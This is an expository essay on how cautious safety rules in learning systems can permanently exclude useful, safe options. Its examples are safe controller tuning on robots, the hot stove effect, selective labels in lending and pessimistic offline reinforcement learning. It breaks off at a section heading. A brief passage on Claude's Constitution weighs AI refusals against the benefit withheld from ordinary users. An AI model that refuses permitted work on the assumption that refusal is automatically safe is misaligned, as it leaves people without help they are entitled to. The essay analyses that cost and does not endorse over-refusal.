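# How cautious safety rules can permanently exclude beneficial behaviour

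## When caution excludes more than it should

A cautious rule lets a system do only what someone has already shown to be acceptably safe. Engineers apply such rules to robots that learn by trial, and AI developers apply them to language models that answer the public. The rules prevent accidents, but they can also forbid something useful and harmless. If the ban stops everyone from trying it, no one ever gathers the evidence that would justify lifting the ban. The problem arises in machine learning, but the reasoning about when a ban is justified comes from decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty.

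### A robot that stays near its first settings

A Furuta pendulum is a pole hinged to an arm that a motor turns in a circle. The motor has to keep the pole upright by moving the arm. The device is fast and unstable, and a badly tuned controller lets the pole fall. In *GoSafe*, Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021) tuned two numbers in the controller of a real Furuta pendulum, which set how strongly the motor responds to the pole's angle and to the arm's angle. They started from settings that worked and ran SafeOpt, an algorithm that tries a new setting only when earlier trials make it very likely to be safe.

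In 20 trials, SafeOpt never left the patch of settings around its starting point. A second patch of safe settings contained a controller slightly better than any in the first, but SafeOpt could not reach it because each trial gives information only about nearby settings, and no chain of safe settings connected the two patches. The team reached the second patch only after adding a backup controller that took over whenever a trial came near danger.

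Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting, has standard terms for such cases. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent that observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. A policy is the rule that says which action to take in each situation, so every pair of pendulum settings is a different policy. The agent looks for the policy with the highest value, which is the total reward it can expect. A constraint is a limit that has to hold whatever the reward. For the pendulum, the angles of the pole and arm both had to stay below 90 degrees.

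A false rejection rules out an option that is good and acceptably safe. SafeOpt falsely rejected the second patch, and more trials under the same rule would not have corrected the error. This is lasting exclusion, where a valuable and acceptably safe behaviour stays forbidden because the rule that forbids it also prevents gathering the evidence that would show it is safe enough.

Most exclusions are of other kinds, two of which appear in an earlier experiment with the same algorithm. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) tuned two settings of a small four-rotor drone. They divided the range into 10,000 combinations and deliberately included some that were certain to crash it. An ordinary optimiser would have started with one of these, because the model's prediction was most uncertain there. SafeOpt never tested that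 combination. The exclusion was correct, and would have remained so however much data was collected.

The fast, smooth controller that the drone ended up with was also off limits at the first flight, when SafeOpt had evidence only for a sluggish but stable starting point. Over 30 flights, none of them unsafe, the permitted region grew until it included the better controller. This too was a false rejection, but it was temporary and took some flying time to correct, whereas the one on the pendulum was not going to be corrected.

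Whether an exclusion is temporary or lasting can depend on where the safety threshold is set. SafeOpt, as Berkenkamp and colleagues used it, permits a setting when its estimated performance, minus twice the model's uncertainty, clears the threshold. They note that the threshold cannot equal the performance of the starting controller. A setting next to the start has about the same estimated performance but more uncertainty, so it would fall just below that threshold. The search would then never move beyond the starting controller, even though the drone and the good controllers available for it were the same.

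### How a learner uses data, and what exploration adds

A learner keeps an estimate of how good each action is and corrects it after every experience. In Q-learning, a common method, Q(s, a) stands for the estimated value of taking action a in state s. After the action has brought a reward r and a new state s′, the learner computes

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The bracket is the difference between what happened and what the learner expected: the reward received, plus the value of the best action a′ available next (scaled by γ, which discounts the future), minus the old estimate. The step size η sets how far the estimate moves. If the old estimate was 2, the reward plus the discounted future value came to 5, and η is 0.1, the new estimate is 2.3. In this simplest form, the learner updates its estimate only for the action it took, so a forbidden action keeps its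 initial estimate. More elaborate learners, such as SafeOpt, also use each result to update their estimates for similar actions, but the effect weakens as the actions become less similar.

A learner's data come from the actions it takes, so if it always takes the action with the best current estimate, it may never find out that another is better. Exploration means sometimes choosing an action in order to learn from it. The crudest method that Murphy describes picks a random action some fixed share of the time, say one time in ten. Another adds a bonus to the reward of actions the learner has seldom tried. Cautious rules do the opposite and subtract a margin for actions the learner knows little about. Both approaches are reasonable, but the bonus can lead to dangerous actions, as with the drone that an ordinary optimiser would have crashed on its first flight, and the margin can rule out good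 ones, as with the pendulum's second patch.

### When blocking is the right choice

Suppose that a behaviour causes harm of size H with probability p and otherwise brings a benefit B, measured in the same unit, while blocking it brings nothing. Allowing it is then worth, on average,

(1 − p)B − pH

This is negative when p(B + H) is larger than B. Blocking is therefore right when

p > B / (B + H)

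If the harm is 1,000 times the benefit, the threshold for blocking a behaviour is a 1/1,001 chance of harm, or about 0.1%. A behaviour with a 0.2% chance of harm should therefore stay blocked, even though it would turn out well 998 times in 1,000.

Doctors have had the same formula for almost fifty years as a rule for when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, trace it to Pauker and Kassirer, who set the treatment threshold at 1/(r + 1), where r is the harm of wrongly doing nothing divided by the harm of wrongly treating. If the decision is whether to block a behaviour, r becomes H/B. Nixon and colleagues also work backwards from a probability to the value of r that would justify treatment, which helps when nobody can put numbers on the harms. For a patient with bacteria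 in the urine, no symptoms and a 6% chance of developing them, antibiotics make sense only if failing to treat is at least (1 − 0.06)/0.06, or about 16, times as bad as treating needlessly. Similarly, anyone who blocks a behaviour with a 6% chance of harm is implicitly judging the harm to be at least about 16 times the benefit, and others can ask whether that is plausible.

A false rejection, then, is not always a bad decision. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) describes a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the full amount, while approving an honest one earns it 2%. Refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, and refusing an honest one loses it $20 because the customer is annoyed. The bank should therefore refuse a $2,000 payment if the chance of fraud is above about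 2.9%, but a $100 payment only if the chance is above about 15%. Most of the large payments it refuses near the threshold will be honest, but refusing them is still the better decision on average.

### What a single decision leaves out

The threshold leaves out the value of what people could learn from a trial and use in later decisions. When the same choice will come up again, that information can be most of the trial's value.

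Suppose the behaviour is either always harmful or always harmless, that p is the chance that it is harmful, and that one trial settles the matter. The choice will recur N times. Blocking throughout still brings nothing. Trying once and then acting on the result brings NB if the behaviour is harmless, and costs H once if it is not. Blocking is now right only when

p > NB / (NB + H)

With the harm still at 1,000 times the benefit, the highest acceptable probability of harm rises from 0.1% for a single use to about 9% for a hundred uses and 50% for a thousand. A rule that always applies the 0.1% threshold would permanently forbid many behaviours that were worth testing once.

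The calculation depends on what p means. Here it represents uncertainty about a fixed fact, which a trial resolves. It can also represent a known frequency, as when one customer in a thousand is a fraud. In that case, serving one honest customer gives almost no information about the next, so the one-shot threshold still applies. People who argue against caution often assume the first meaning and those who argue for it often assume the second, although real cases usually involve both.

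Engineers also have to decide how many failures to accept during trials. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) separates methods in which every trial has to respect the safety limit from methods in which only the final result has to. Other methods fall in between and allow a fixed number of failures. Baumann and colleagues ran a method that permits failures on their pendulum, and it found a controller about as good as the best in the second patch. It needed only 28 trials in one run, with 10 failures, and 18 in another, with 7 failures. The pendulum survived, but Baumann and colleagues expect that a more fragile robot would have been severely damaged.

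Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, observed that nearly all exploration methods assume ergodicity, meaning that the learner can eventually get from any state to any other and so can recover from any mistake. This assumption fails when a mistake ends the experiment, as when a robot helicopter crashes and cannot put itself back in the air.

Irreversible harm changes the arithmetic, because a failed trial then forfeits everything the machine would have gone on to do. Let w be what it already earns on each occasion, and B the extra that the new behaviour would add. A fatal trial costs H plus Nw, and the threshold becomes

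NB / (NB + H + Nw)

The highest acceptable risk never exceeds B/(B + w), however large N grows. If the new behaviour would improve the machine's output by 1%, a risk of destroying the machine much above 1% is too high, even if the machine would otherwise run forever. A long horizon made a trial attractive when mistakes were survivable, but it doesn't help here because the potential loss grows as fast as the potential gain.

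Moldovan and Abbeel propose that a learner explore only with policies that let it return to its starting state with a chosen probability. This restriction can speed up learning. In their simulations, which included a Martian landscape, their method explored better than unrestricted methods, whose mistakes cut exploration short. But working out exactly which policies meet the condition is computationally intractable in general, so their algorithm uses a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. As a result, it forbids some policies that are safe enough.

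### Why developers choose caution

For robots, the reason for caution is mostly physical. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, point out that a failure can seriously damage a robot and its surroundings, at a stage when engineers are still very unsure how the machine will behave. Companies that serve the public also have to consider their reputations and the risk of lawsuits. *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its language model Claude to behave, includes legal, political and financial harm to Anthropic among the harms to weigh, along with harm to the world. Claude usually cannot check who is asking, and the same message may come from thousands of people, so each answer is in effect a policy for all of them. On this view, some tasks are dangerous enough to refuse even if only one user in a million could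 do harm with them. By the one-shot formula, that is reasonable if the harm is about a million times the benefit to an ordinary user. The document would therefore have Claude withhold help that could contribute to a bioweapon, even from someone who is probably doing vaccine research. It also says that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe.

Elkan defines an opportunity cost as a forgone benefit rather than an actual penalty, and warns that people easily account for such costs incorrectly. An accident leaves evidence, such as wreckage or a complaint, but excluding a useful behaviour leaves no record of the missed benefit, because developers see outcomes only for what they allowed. A developer can therefore set a threshold carefully, using the best available estimates of p, B and H, and have no way to notice that one of those estimates was badly wrong.

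The drone and the pendulum used the same algorithm, but only the drone's rule corrected itself. Whether such an error has lasting effects therefore depends on what keeps the behaviour excluded. What people can do about it depends on how much they can learn about the behaviour without running the trial the rule is meant to prevent.

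## Why a wrong rejection goes uncorrected

The pendulum's second patch of safe settings stayed out of reach because SafeOpt learned only from the trials it allowed. Learners with no safety rule can get stuck in the same way. *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (Rich and Gureckis, 2015) describes someone who tries a weekly lecture series, happens to hear a boring talk and never returns. The series is usually good, but this person will go on believing it is dull. Someone who hears an outstanding talk in a dull series makes the opposite mistake, but will probably go again and soon correct it.

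Like any learner with one-sided feedback, the lecture-goer sees outcomes only for the options they allow. A wrong rejection therefore tends to last, while a wrongly allowed option tends to be corrected because its outcomes reveal the mistake.

### The hot stove effect

A learner keeps choosing an option it overrates, and the results lower its estimate, but it stops choosing an option it underrates, so that estimate stays too low. Denrell and March named this asymmetry the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001). The name refers to Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too.

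Denrell and March showed that repeating whatever has worked is enough to produce the aversion to risk and resistance to change often seen in people and organisations. Observers usually put these down to temperament or culture. A risky option suffers most because its results vary more, so it is more likely to start with a bad run.

### A five-trial example

Suppose option A pays 0.5 every time. Option B pays 1 when it succeeds and nothing when it fails, and it succeeds 60% of the time, so it is worth 0.6 on average. A learner that does not know this tries B five times and drops it for good if fewer than three trials succeed. The chance of two successes or fewer is

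0.4⁵ + 5(0.6)(0.4⁴) + 10(0.6²)(0.4³) ≈ 0.010 + 0.077 + 0.230 = 0.317

Nearly one learner in three gives up the better option, and then loses 0.1 per round forever.

A longer trial makes this less likely but does more harm if B turns out to be bad. In the table, the learner keeps B only if more than half of the trials succeed.

| Trials of B | Chance of dropping B if it succeeds 60% of the time | Average loss from this over the next 1,000 rounds | Average cost of the trial if B succeeds 40% of the time |
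|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.317 | 31.7 | 0.5 |
| 25 | 0.154 | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| 101 | 0.021 | 2.1 | 10.1 |

Now suppose B's success rate is only 0.4, which is 0.1 lower than A's. Five trials mislead the learner as often as before, because three or more succeed with probability 0.317 and the learner then keeps B. But it is now using B and can go on checking. If it drops B as soon as successes fall below half of all trials, it is certain to drop B eventually, after about 13 more trials on average, losing about 1.3 successes in total. A learner that wrongly dropped B when B was better loses that much every 13 rounds.

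However, continued checking makes the learner more likely to lose a good option. If the learner applies the same check to the B that succeeds 60% of the time, the chance of losing B rises from 0.317 to about 0.53, because a run of bad luck at any later point can also remove B permanently.

The problem also arises with other numbers. In *Bandit Social Learning*, Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) modelled customers who arrive one at a time, see all earlier results for two products and pick the one that looks better. Each product starts with N trials. When the products are too similar for those trials to show reliably which is better, the chance that nobody ever picks the better one again shrinks no faster than 1/√N, so quadrupling the initial trials at best roughly halves it. The same limit holds if customers judge each product by a cautious, low estimate.

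Customers who use a product several times have a reason to experiment for their own benefit, as when someone tries several prompts on an AI system. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) finds that this private experimenting is not enough in a model where each try carries a small penalty. However many tries each person gets, as long as that number is fixed, there is some chance that the group abandons the better option. The loss matters less when there are many good alternatives, because a learner that never explores on purpose then quickly settles on a near-best one (*Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits*, 2021).

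### Fewer trials instead of none

A firm that has had bad luck with graduates of one university may still hire a few of them when it cannot fill its posts from elsewhere. Denrell (2020), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, showed that such a firm will tend to underrate them even so. Sampling an option less after poor results is enough to cause the bias, even if the learner never avoids the option completely.

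In one of Denrell's examples, payoffs average zero with a standard deviation of 1. The learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. If the first two average +1, the ten new samples, which average zero, bring the expected average down to 1/6. If the first two average −1, the single new sample brings it up only to −2/3. Because bad luck is corrected less than good luck, the final average across all learners is −0.141 instead of zero, and 58.7% of learners end up below zero. Denrell proved that the bias is downward for any distribution of payoffs, provided that the learner takes more new samples the better the first ones look.

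A plain average ignores how much evidence lies behind it. A Bayesian learner accounts for this by starting from a prior, a description of how good options of this kind tend to be, and moving away from it only as far as the evidence justifies. If the prior is accurate, such learners are right on average, in that the mean of their final beliefs equals the mean of the prior. Even so, Denrell found that more than half of them end with a belief below that mean when payoffs and prior both follow a normal distribution.

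The two results are compatible because learners with low beliefs have few samples and so stay close to the prior, while a smaller number of learners have many samples and hold strongly favourable beliefs. Most learners therefore think their option is worse than average, although only half of the options are. They already reason as well as their data allow, so only different data would help.

### Bail, loans and selective labels

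In machine learning, a label is the recorded outcome that a predictive model trains on. Labels are selective when a decision determines whether there is an outcome to record. A judge finds out whether a defendant returns to court without committing another offence only if the judge grants bail, and a bank finds out whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. A refused applicant has no repayment outcome at all, because there was never a loan to repay.

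Records collected under a bad rule can make that rule look good. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) considers a lender whose first rule applies a fixed cut-off and wrongly excludes a group that would repay often enough to be profitable. The lender then looks for the rule that performs best on its records. Because those records contain nobody from the excluded group, a rule that continues to exclude it can score as well as any other, however many records of the same kind the lender collects.

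### When the best plan is to stop

A lender that knows about the problem can allow for it. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, worked out the best plan for the simplest case, in which applicants are indistinguishable and each repays with the same unknown probability p. A repaid loan earns 1 − c, a default costs c and a refusal earns nothing, so lending is profitable on average when p is above c. The lender also discounts the future, so each applicant counts γ times as much as the one before, with γ slightly below 1.

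The best plan is to lend while the estimated repayment rate is above a cut-off that starts below c and rises towards it as outcomes accumulate. Early on, a loan brings information as well as money, so the lender should accept some applicants at an expected loss. Later the information is worth less, so the lender becomes stricter. Wei points out that this is unfair in its own way, since early applicants get a benefit of the doubt that later ones do not.

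Suppose c = 0.8 and γ = 0.99, values that Wei also uses. If the lender's only evidence is that 3 of 4 borrowers repaid, it estimates a 75% chance of repayment, so the next loan loses 0.05 on average. Lending is still the right choice, because even a crude plan that stops if either of the next two borrowers defaults, and otherwise lends forever, is worth about 1.9.

If 300 of 400 borrowers repaid, the estimate is again 75%, but the lender should stop lending. The chance that p is above 0.8 is only about 1%. Even learning the exact value of p would be worth less than the 0.05 the lender expects to lose on the next loan.

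Once the lender stops lending, it sees no new outcomes, so its estimate stays at 75% and the decision is final. In about one such case in a hundred, the lender permanently shuts out applicants who were worth lending to, even though it followed the best available plan. A lasting exclusion is therefore not proof that someone chose a bad rule.

The result depends on how much the future counts. With γ = 0.99, the whole future counts about as much as 100 applicants, so discounting limits the value of a trial much as a small N did in the earlier threshold. Wei also considered a lender that cares only about its average reward over an unlimited future. That lender should never permanently stop lending, because any temporary loss from learning disappears in the average. In *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, Wei (2021) extended the discounted plan to several types of applicants by using a separate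 cut-off for each.

### Retraining on accepted cases

Instead of planning ahead in this way, a lender might fit a model to its latest records, use it for a while and then refit it. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) examines this practice when labels are selective, meaning that the records cover only accepted applicants. Performative prediction is the study of models that change the population they make predictions about, as when people adjust their finances to meet a lender's criteria. If the lender sees everyone's outcomes and people react mildly enough, repeated retraining is guaranteed to settle on a stable model, one that best fits the population it brings about, but this guarantee fails with selective labels.

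The proof uses a small example in which the population does not react and every applicant would repay. Nine in ten applicants have the feature value −1, and one in ten has +1. The model calculates each applicant's score by multiplying this value by a setting θ, which can range from zero to some maximum. A higher score means a higher predicted chance of repayment, and the lender accepts anyone whose score is zero or higher.

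At any θ above zero, the lender accepts only the +1 group. They all repay, so the next fit raises θ to its maximum, because that gives their repayment the highest predicted probability. This pushes the scores of the −1 group even lower. If the lender could see everyone's outcomes, the best fit would be θ = 0, and the lender would accept everyone. The example is deliberately extreme, since a model with only one setting cannot represent that both groups repay. But it shows that retraining can increase a model's confidence in a wrong rule without any observed outcome contradicting the rule.

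Valdrighi and colleagues propose a remedy that keeps rejected applicants in the training data, since the lender knows their features but not their outcomes. For each rejected applicant, the method calculates a range that must contain the true chance of repayment. It then penalises the model roughly as if the true chance were at whichever end of the range makes the prediction worse. The method derives these ranges from accepted applicants. If the chance of repayment can change by at most L for each unit of difference between two people, the repayment rate of accepted applicants limits how high or low the chance can be for similar applicants who were rejected.

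How much this helps depends on L. In the two-group example, if the lender knows nothing about L, the method settles at a θ of about 0.105, which is close to the correct value of zero, but the lender still rejects the same nine in ten applicants. If the lender knows that L is at most 0.15, then the −1 group, which is two units away from the +1 group, must have at least a 70% chance of repaying. The method then brings θ back to zero and the lender accepts everyone. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that their method stays within a certain distance of the stable model, but a model can be close to the right one and still reject applicants it should accept, as happens here when the lender knows nothing about L.

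They also simulated a lender with 100,000 applicants, using credit-score data, over 400 rounds of retraining. Given the correct L, the method predicted repayment almost as well as a lender that saw every outcome. But most rejections in this simulation were probably correct, since the method's limits put the average rejected applicant's chance of repaying between 16% and 24%, and acceptance required a prediction of at least 50%. The simulation is therefore better evidence that the method predicts well than that it restores access for good applicants.

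The lender cannot learn L from accepted applicants alone, because two populations can look identical among the accepted and differ among the rejected. It needs outside knowledge or must accept some applicants at random. When Valdrighi and colleagues simulated 2,000 random acceptances, they estimated L at 0.287, compared with a true value of 0.15. An overestimate only makes the ranges wider than necessary, and the predictions remained almost as good.

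### What breaks the loop

The most direct solution is to make the learner retry what it has rejected. In the five-trial example, a learner that has dropped B could still try it in one round out of a hundred. If B is worse by 0.1, the learner loses an average of 0.001 per round by doing this. If B is better by 0.1, the learner will eventually discover this and stop losing 0.1 per round. Kilbertus and colleagues recommend something similar for lending, with rules that give every kind of applicant some chance of acceptance. In the customer model of Banihashem and colleagues, a small share of optimists, who judge products by a high estimate, can greatly reduce the loss for everyone. All of this assumes that a failed retry does limited damage, so it doesn't apply when a failure would destroy the machine.

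Retries can also happen by accident. Denrell and March found that a learner that adapts slowly, imprecisely or with a poor memory is more willing to try risky and new options. However, it also stays longer with options that really are bad. Outside events can force a retry too. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), a review chapter, cites a study by Larcom, Rauch and Willems of the benefits of forced experimentation on the London Underground, where a strike kept commuters from their usual routes.

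Variation between cases can correct a wrong rejection without deliberate exploration. If cases vary enough, the option that looks best changes from one to the next, so every option gets some trials. A lender that is too suspicious of self-employed applicants may still accept those with large savings, and their repayments will improve its opinion of self-employment. Banihashem and colleagues cite proofs that a learner with no deliberate exploration can do nearly as well as possible under such conditions. The proofs assume that each feature contributes to the outcome in a simple, additive way, so that what the learner finds in one case applies to others. A flat ban on self-employed applicants would prevent this correction, because no amount of savings would get one accepted.

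A learner can also be misled by applying what it learns about one option to others. The proof in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) involves a decoy, an option that is not the best but looks best under a mistaken theory of how the options compare. Unlucky early data can lead the learner to adopt this theory. The decoy's results then keep matching the theory's predictions, so the learner chooses the decoy forever.

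Finally, the learner may be able to see the outcomes of decisions it did not make. Courts and banks employ many decision-makers, and a lenient one approves people whom a strict one would refuse. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses these differences to bound how well rejected people would have done.

Rich and Gureckis tested the value of outside information in an experiment with 101 people, who played beekeepers deciding which hives to harvest. Of the 16 kinds of bee, the dangerous ones had a particular combination of two features. Some participants learned a hive's outcome only if they harvested it, while the others also learned what the hives they avoided would have given them. In a later test without feedback, the better-informed group chose correctly 81.5% of the time and the other group 71.5%. The less-informed group had tended to rely on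 one of the two features, which led them to avoid harmless bees along with dangerous ones. The better-informed group did not earn significantly more, partly because a few of its members harvested almost everything.

The less-informed group saw fewer outcomes overall, which could have explained the difference. Rich and Gureckis tested this with a computer model of the task. The model kept avoiding some of the good hives when it was given outcomes only for the hives it chose to harvest, but it developed no such bias when it was given the same number of outcomes for hives picked at random.

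## Pessimism when learning from a fixed dataset

The simplest way to correct a wrong rejection is to try the rejected option again, but this is impossible in offline reinforcement learning. The learner has to work out a policy from a fixed set of records of what someone else did and what followed, without taking any actions of its own. Engineers use this approach where experiments are expensive or dangerous, as in healthcare and autonomous driving.

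A learner is limited by its dataset's coverage, which is how well the data represent the situations a policy would meet and the actions it would take. Suppose a hospital's records include thousands of patients who received the standard dose of a drug, a dozen who received a double dose and none who received half. These records alone can't establish how well a half dose works, but the learner still has to rank it against the other doses. Most offline methods respond with pessimism, scoring each option by a low estimate of its value and lowering that estimate further when there are fewer data on the option. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the resulting policy avoids the parts of a problem where the data are uninformative, even if the true value there is high.

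### Why naive learners choose overrated actions

The Q-learning update described earlier includes the term max Q(s′, a′), the value of the best action available next. That action may never occur in a fixed dataset, in which case its estimate is either the learner's initial value or a neural network's extrapolation from other actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the maximum can select such an action just because its arbitrary estimate is high. The update then passes the error back to the previous state. An offline learner cannot correct the error by trying the action before deployment.

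The problem can arise even without neural networks or long chains of decisions. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) gives an example with a single decision and 1,000 actions, each of which either succeeds or fails. Action 1 succeeds 99% of the time and the other 999 succeed 1% of the time. The dataset has 10,000 trials of action 1 and one trial of each of the others. At least one of those 999 single trials will almost certainly succeed, since the chance that they all fail is about 4 in 100,000. A naive learner, which takes the averages at face value, estimates a success rate of 100% for any action whose single trial succeeded and about 99% for action 1, so it picks an action that nearly always fails.

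Choosing a policy for a task with many states is like choosing among a huge number of actions. A task with 20 states and 4 actions in each has 4²⁰ possible policies, about a trillion, and no dataset can cover more than a small part of them well. Buckman and colleagues argue that bad policies vastly outnumber good ones in most real tasks, so a policy that looks best because of an error is probably bad.

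### One overestimate can ruin the choice

Buckman and colleagues prove a bound on how much a learner can lose by choosing according to its estimates. Let f(x) be the true value of option x and f̂(x) the learner's estimate. Let x* be the best option and x̂ the one with the highest estimate. Then

f(x*) − f(x̂) ≤ minₓ { [f(x*) − f(x)] + [f(x) − f̂(x)] } + maxₓ { f̂(x) − f(x) }

The minimum is the smallest sum, across all options, of an option's shortfall from the best and the amount by which the learner underrates it. It is small if even one good option has a fair estimate, however badly the learner underrates the rest. The maximum is the largest overestimate of any option, so overrating a single option can make it large. With the 1,000 actions, action 1 makes the minimum about zero, but the lucky actions have an estimate of 1 and a true value of 0.01, which makes the maximum 0.99. The learner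 loses 0.98, almost as much as the bound allows.

Pessimism uses this difference. If the learner lowers its estimates until none is too high, the maximum contributes nothing to the loss. The minimum grows but stays small as long as the data cover at least one good policy well. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that the standard guarantees for learners without pessimism require good data on every policy they might choose, whereas a pessimistic learner can compete with any single policy that the data cover well.

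That guarantee compares the learner only with policies that the data covers well. If the data doesn't cover a much better policy, the learner can miss it and still satisfy the bound. Pessimism therefore replaces overestimates with underestimates, which tend to persist.

Buckman and colleagues point out that lowering every estimate by the same amount would achieve nothing, because the options would keep the same ranking. The penalty has to differ between options, and these differences determine which options the learner excludes.

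### Penalties for uncertainty and for departing from the data

One form of pessimism penalises uncertainty. The penalty on an action shrinks as trials of it accumulate, so with enough data on every action the learner finds the best policy. The other form, which Buckman and colleagues call proximal, penalises a policy for choosing differently from whoever produced the data, and this penalty doesn't shrink as the dataset grows.

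Suppose that a clinic gave treatment A to 90% of its patients and treatment B to 10%, and that A succeeds 50% of the time and B 60%. A proximal learner is considering giving B to a share q of future patients. If the penalty is 0.2 times the change in that share, the policy's score is

0.5(1 − q) + 0.6q − 0.2 |q − 0.1|

Raising q above 0.1 adds 0.1 to the learner's score per unit of q and subtracts 0.2, so the learner keeps q at 0.1. It would do the same even if ten million records established beyond doubt that B was better. The exclusion comes from the scoring rule, not from missing evidence.

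As Buckman and colleagues increased the dataset from one recorded step to 200,000 in an experiment on an 8-by-8 grid, the learner that penalised uncertainty approached the best policy, but the proximal learner did not. In Freeway, one of the simplified Atari games they also tested, a proximal learner barely improved on copying the data, although a naive learner came close to the best possible play when the data were moderately varied.

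Engineers used proximal penalties anyway because they are easy to compute. In 2020, Buckman and colleagues saw no sound way to measure a neural network's uncertainty. They thought that a common workaround, training several networks on the same data and treating their disagreement as uncertainty, had a weak theoretical basis.

### A promising action with four trials

The penalty for uncertainty has its own way of excluding good actions, which a small calculation makes visible. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, use a standard lower confidence bound, the average result minus a margin for uncertainty:

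score = average − √(2 ln(k/δ)) / √n

Here k is the number of actions, n is the number of trials of the action in question, and δ is the accepted chance that at least one true average lies outside its margin. The formula applies when true averages lie between 0 and 1 and individual results vary around them with a standard deviation of at most about 1.

With two actions and a 5% error rate, the top of the fraction is √(2 ln 40), or about 2.72.

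| | Trials | Average result | Margin | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| Action 2 | 4 | 0.9 | 1.36 | −0.46 |

The learner picks action 1 because its score is much higher. For action 2 to win with the same average, its margin would have to fall below 0.43, which takes 41 trials. The dataset has four, and the chosen policy will never run the other 37. Any records of that policy added later will all be trials of action 1. These would raise action 1's score towards 0.5, and action 2 would then need 47 trials to win.

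The exact numbers depend on how noisy the results are. If every individual result had to lie between 0 and 1, the margins would be half as wide and 11 trials would be enough, but four would still be too few.

Action 2 may well be better. Suppose the results follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that before the trials action 2's true average was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. After four trials averaging 0.9, the chance that action 2 is better than action 1 is about two in three, and its expected value is about 0.61. A learner maximising expected reward would choose it even for a single use. The pessimistic learner accepts an expected reward about 0.11 lower in exchange for near certainty that the true average of its chosen action is about 0.5.

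### Why pessimism is still usually the better bet

The same formula can also describe a neutral learner, which compares plain averages without the margin, and an optimistic one, which adds the margin and so favours the actions with the fewest trials. Xiao and colleagues compared these two with the pessimistic learner by their worst case, the largest expected loss each could have on any problem with the same number of trials of each action. A rule is minimax optimal if no other rule has a smaller worst case. All three are minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor, because the worst case depends mainly on the action with the fewest trials, and no rule can make up for the missing data.

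The rules perform very differently on particular problems. If the data cover only bad actions, the pessimistic rule picks one of them, while the optimistic rule picks a good action with little data. If the data cover a good action but leave out the bad ones, the pessimistic rule does well and the optimistic rule picks a bad one. Xiao and colleagues proved that no rule comes within a constant factor of the best achievable result on every problem.

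Their argument for pessimism is that the problems that suit it are more common. Take k actions of different quality, and let the data cover m of them extremely well and include only one trial of each of the others. If every set of m actions is equally likely to be the covered one, the pessimist has a better guarantee than the optimist with probability at least

1 − m!(k − m)! / k!

For 10 actions with 5 covered, this is 1 − 1/252, or about 99.6%, because there are 252 ways to choose 5 actions from 10 and optimism comes out ahead only when the covered five are the worst five. The result compares upper limits on the two rules' losses, not the losses themselves. In simulations, though, the share of problems on which pessimism did best of the three rules also approached 100% as the number of actions grew. With only two actions, pessimism and optimism each did best half the time.

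Pessimism can exclude the best action even when it is a better bet than optimism. In the same example, the best of the ten actions is outside the covered five half the time, and the pessimist then never chooses it. The loss may be modest, since the best covered action has an average rank of 11/6, or about 1.8, among the ten.

These odds assume that coverage is unrelated to quality. They wouldn't apply if an earlier safety rule had determined which actions people tried. Such a rule might have excluded the most dangerous actions, which would help the pessimist, or the most effective ones, which would hurt it.

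Xiao and colleagues also justify pessimism with a weighted criterion, which measures a rule's loss on each problem relative to how hard it is to estimate the value of the best action. By this standard pessimism is nearly optimal, and the other two rules can do arbitrarily worse. This is because the pessimist loses at most twice the margin of the best action, as long as every true average lies within its margin. In the two-action example, this limit is 0.05 if action 1 is best and 2.7 if action 2 is best. The second limit guarantees nothing, because no loss can exceed 1. The criterion therefore favours pessimism partly because it gives little weight to any rule's losses when the best action has hardly any data, which is when a pessimist excludes that action.

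Good coverage is hard to obtain in tasks with many steps. *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lee and colleagues, 2021) examines data from a policy fixed in advance, as often happens when stakeholders have to approve it first. The number of episodes needed to guarantee a near-optimal result grows exponentially with the length of the task or the number of states, whichever is smaller. For example, if a lock opens only after one particular sequence of ten moves, with four possible moves each time, a policy that moves at random opens it about once in a million episodes. Starting from a nearly optimal policy does not remove the exponential growth. Xiao, Lee and colleagues also found that the encouraging results in offline learning came almost entirely from datasets recorded by a slightly randomised version of a near-optimal policy. Such data suit pessimistic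 methods, and the researchers call this way of collecting them unrealistic.

### Penalising unseen actions less

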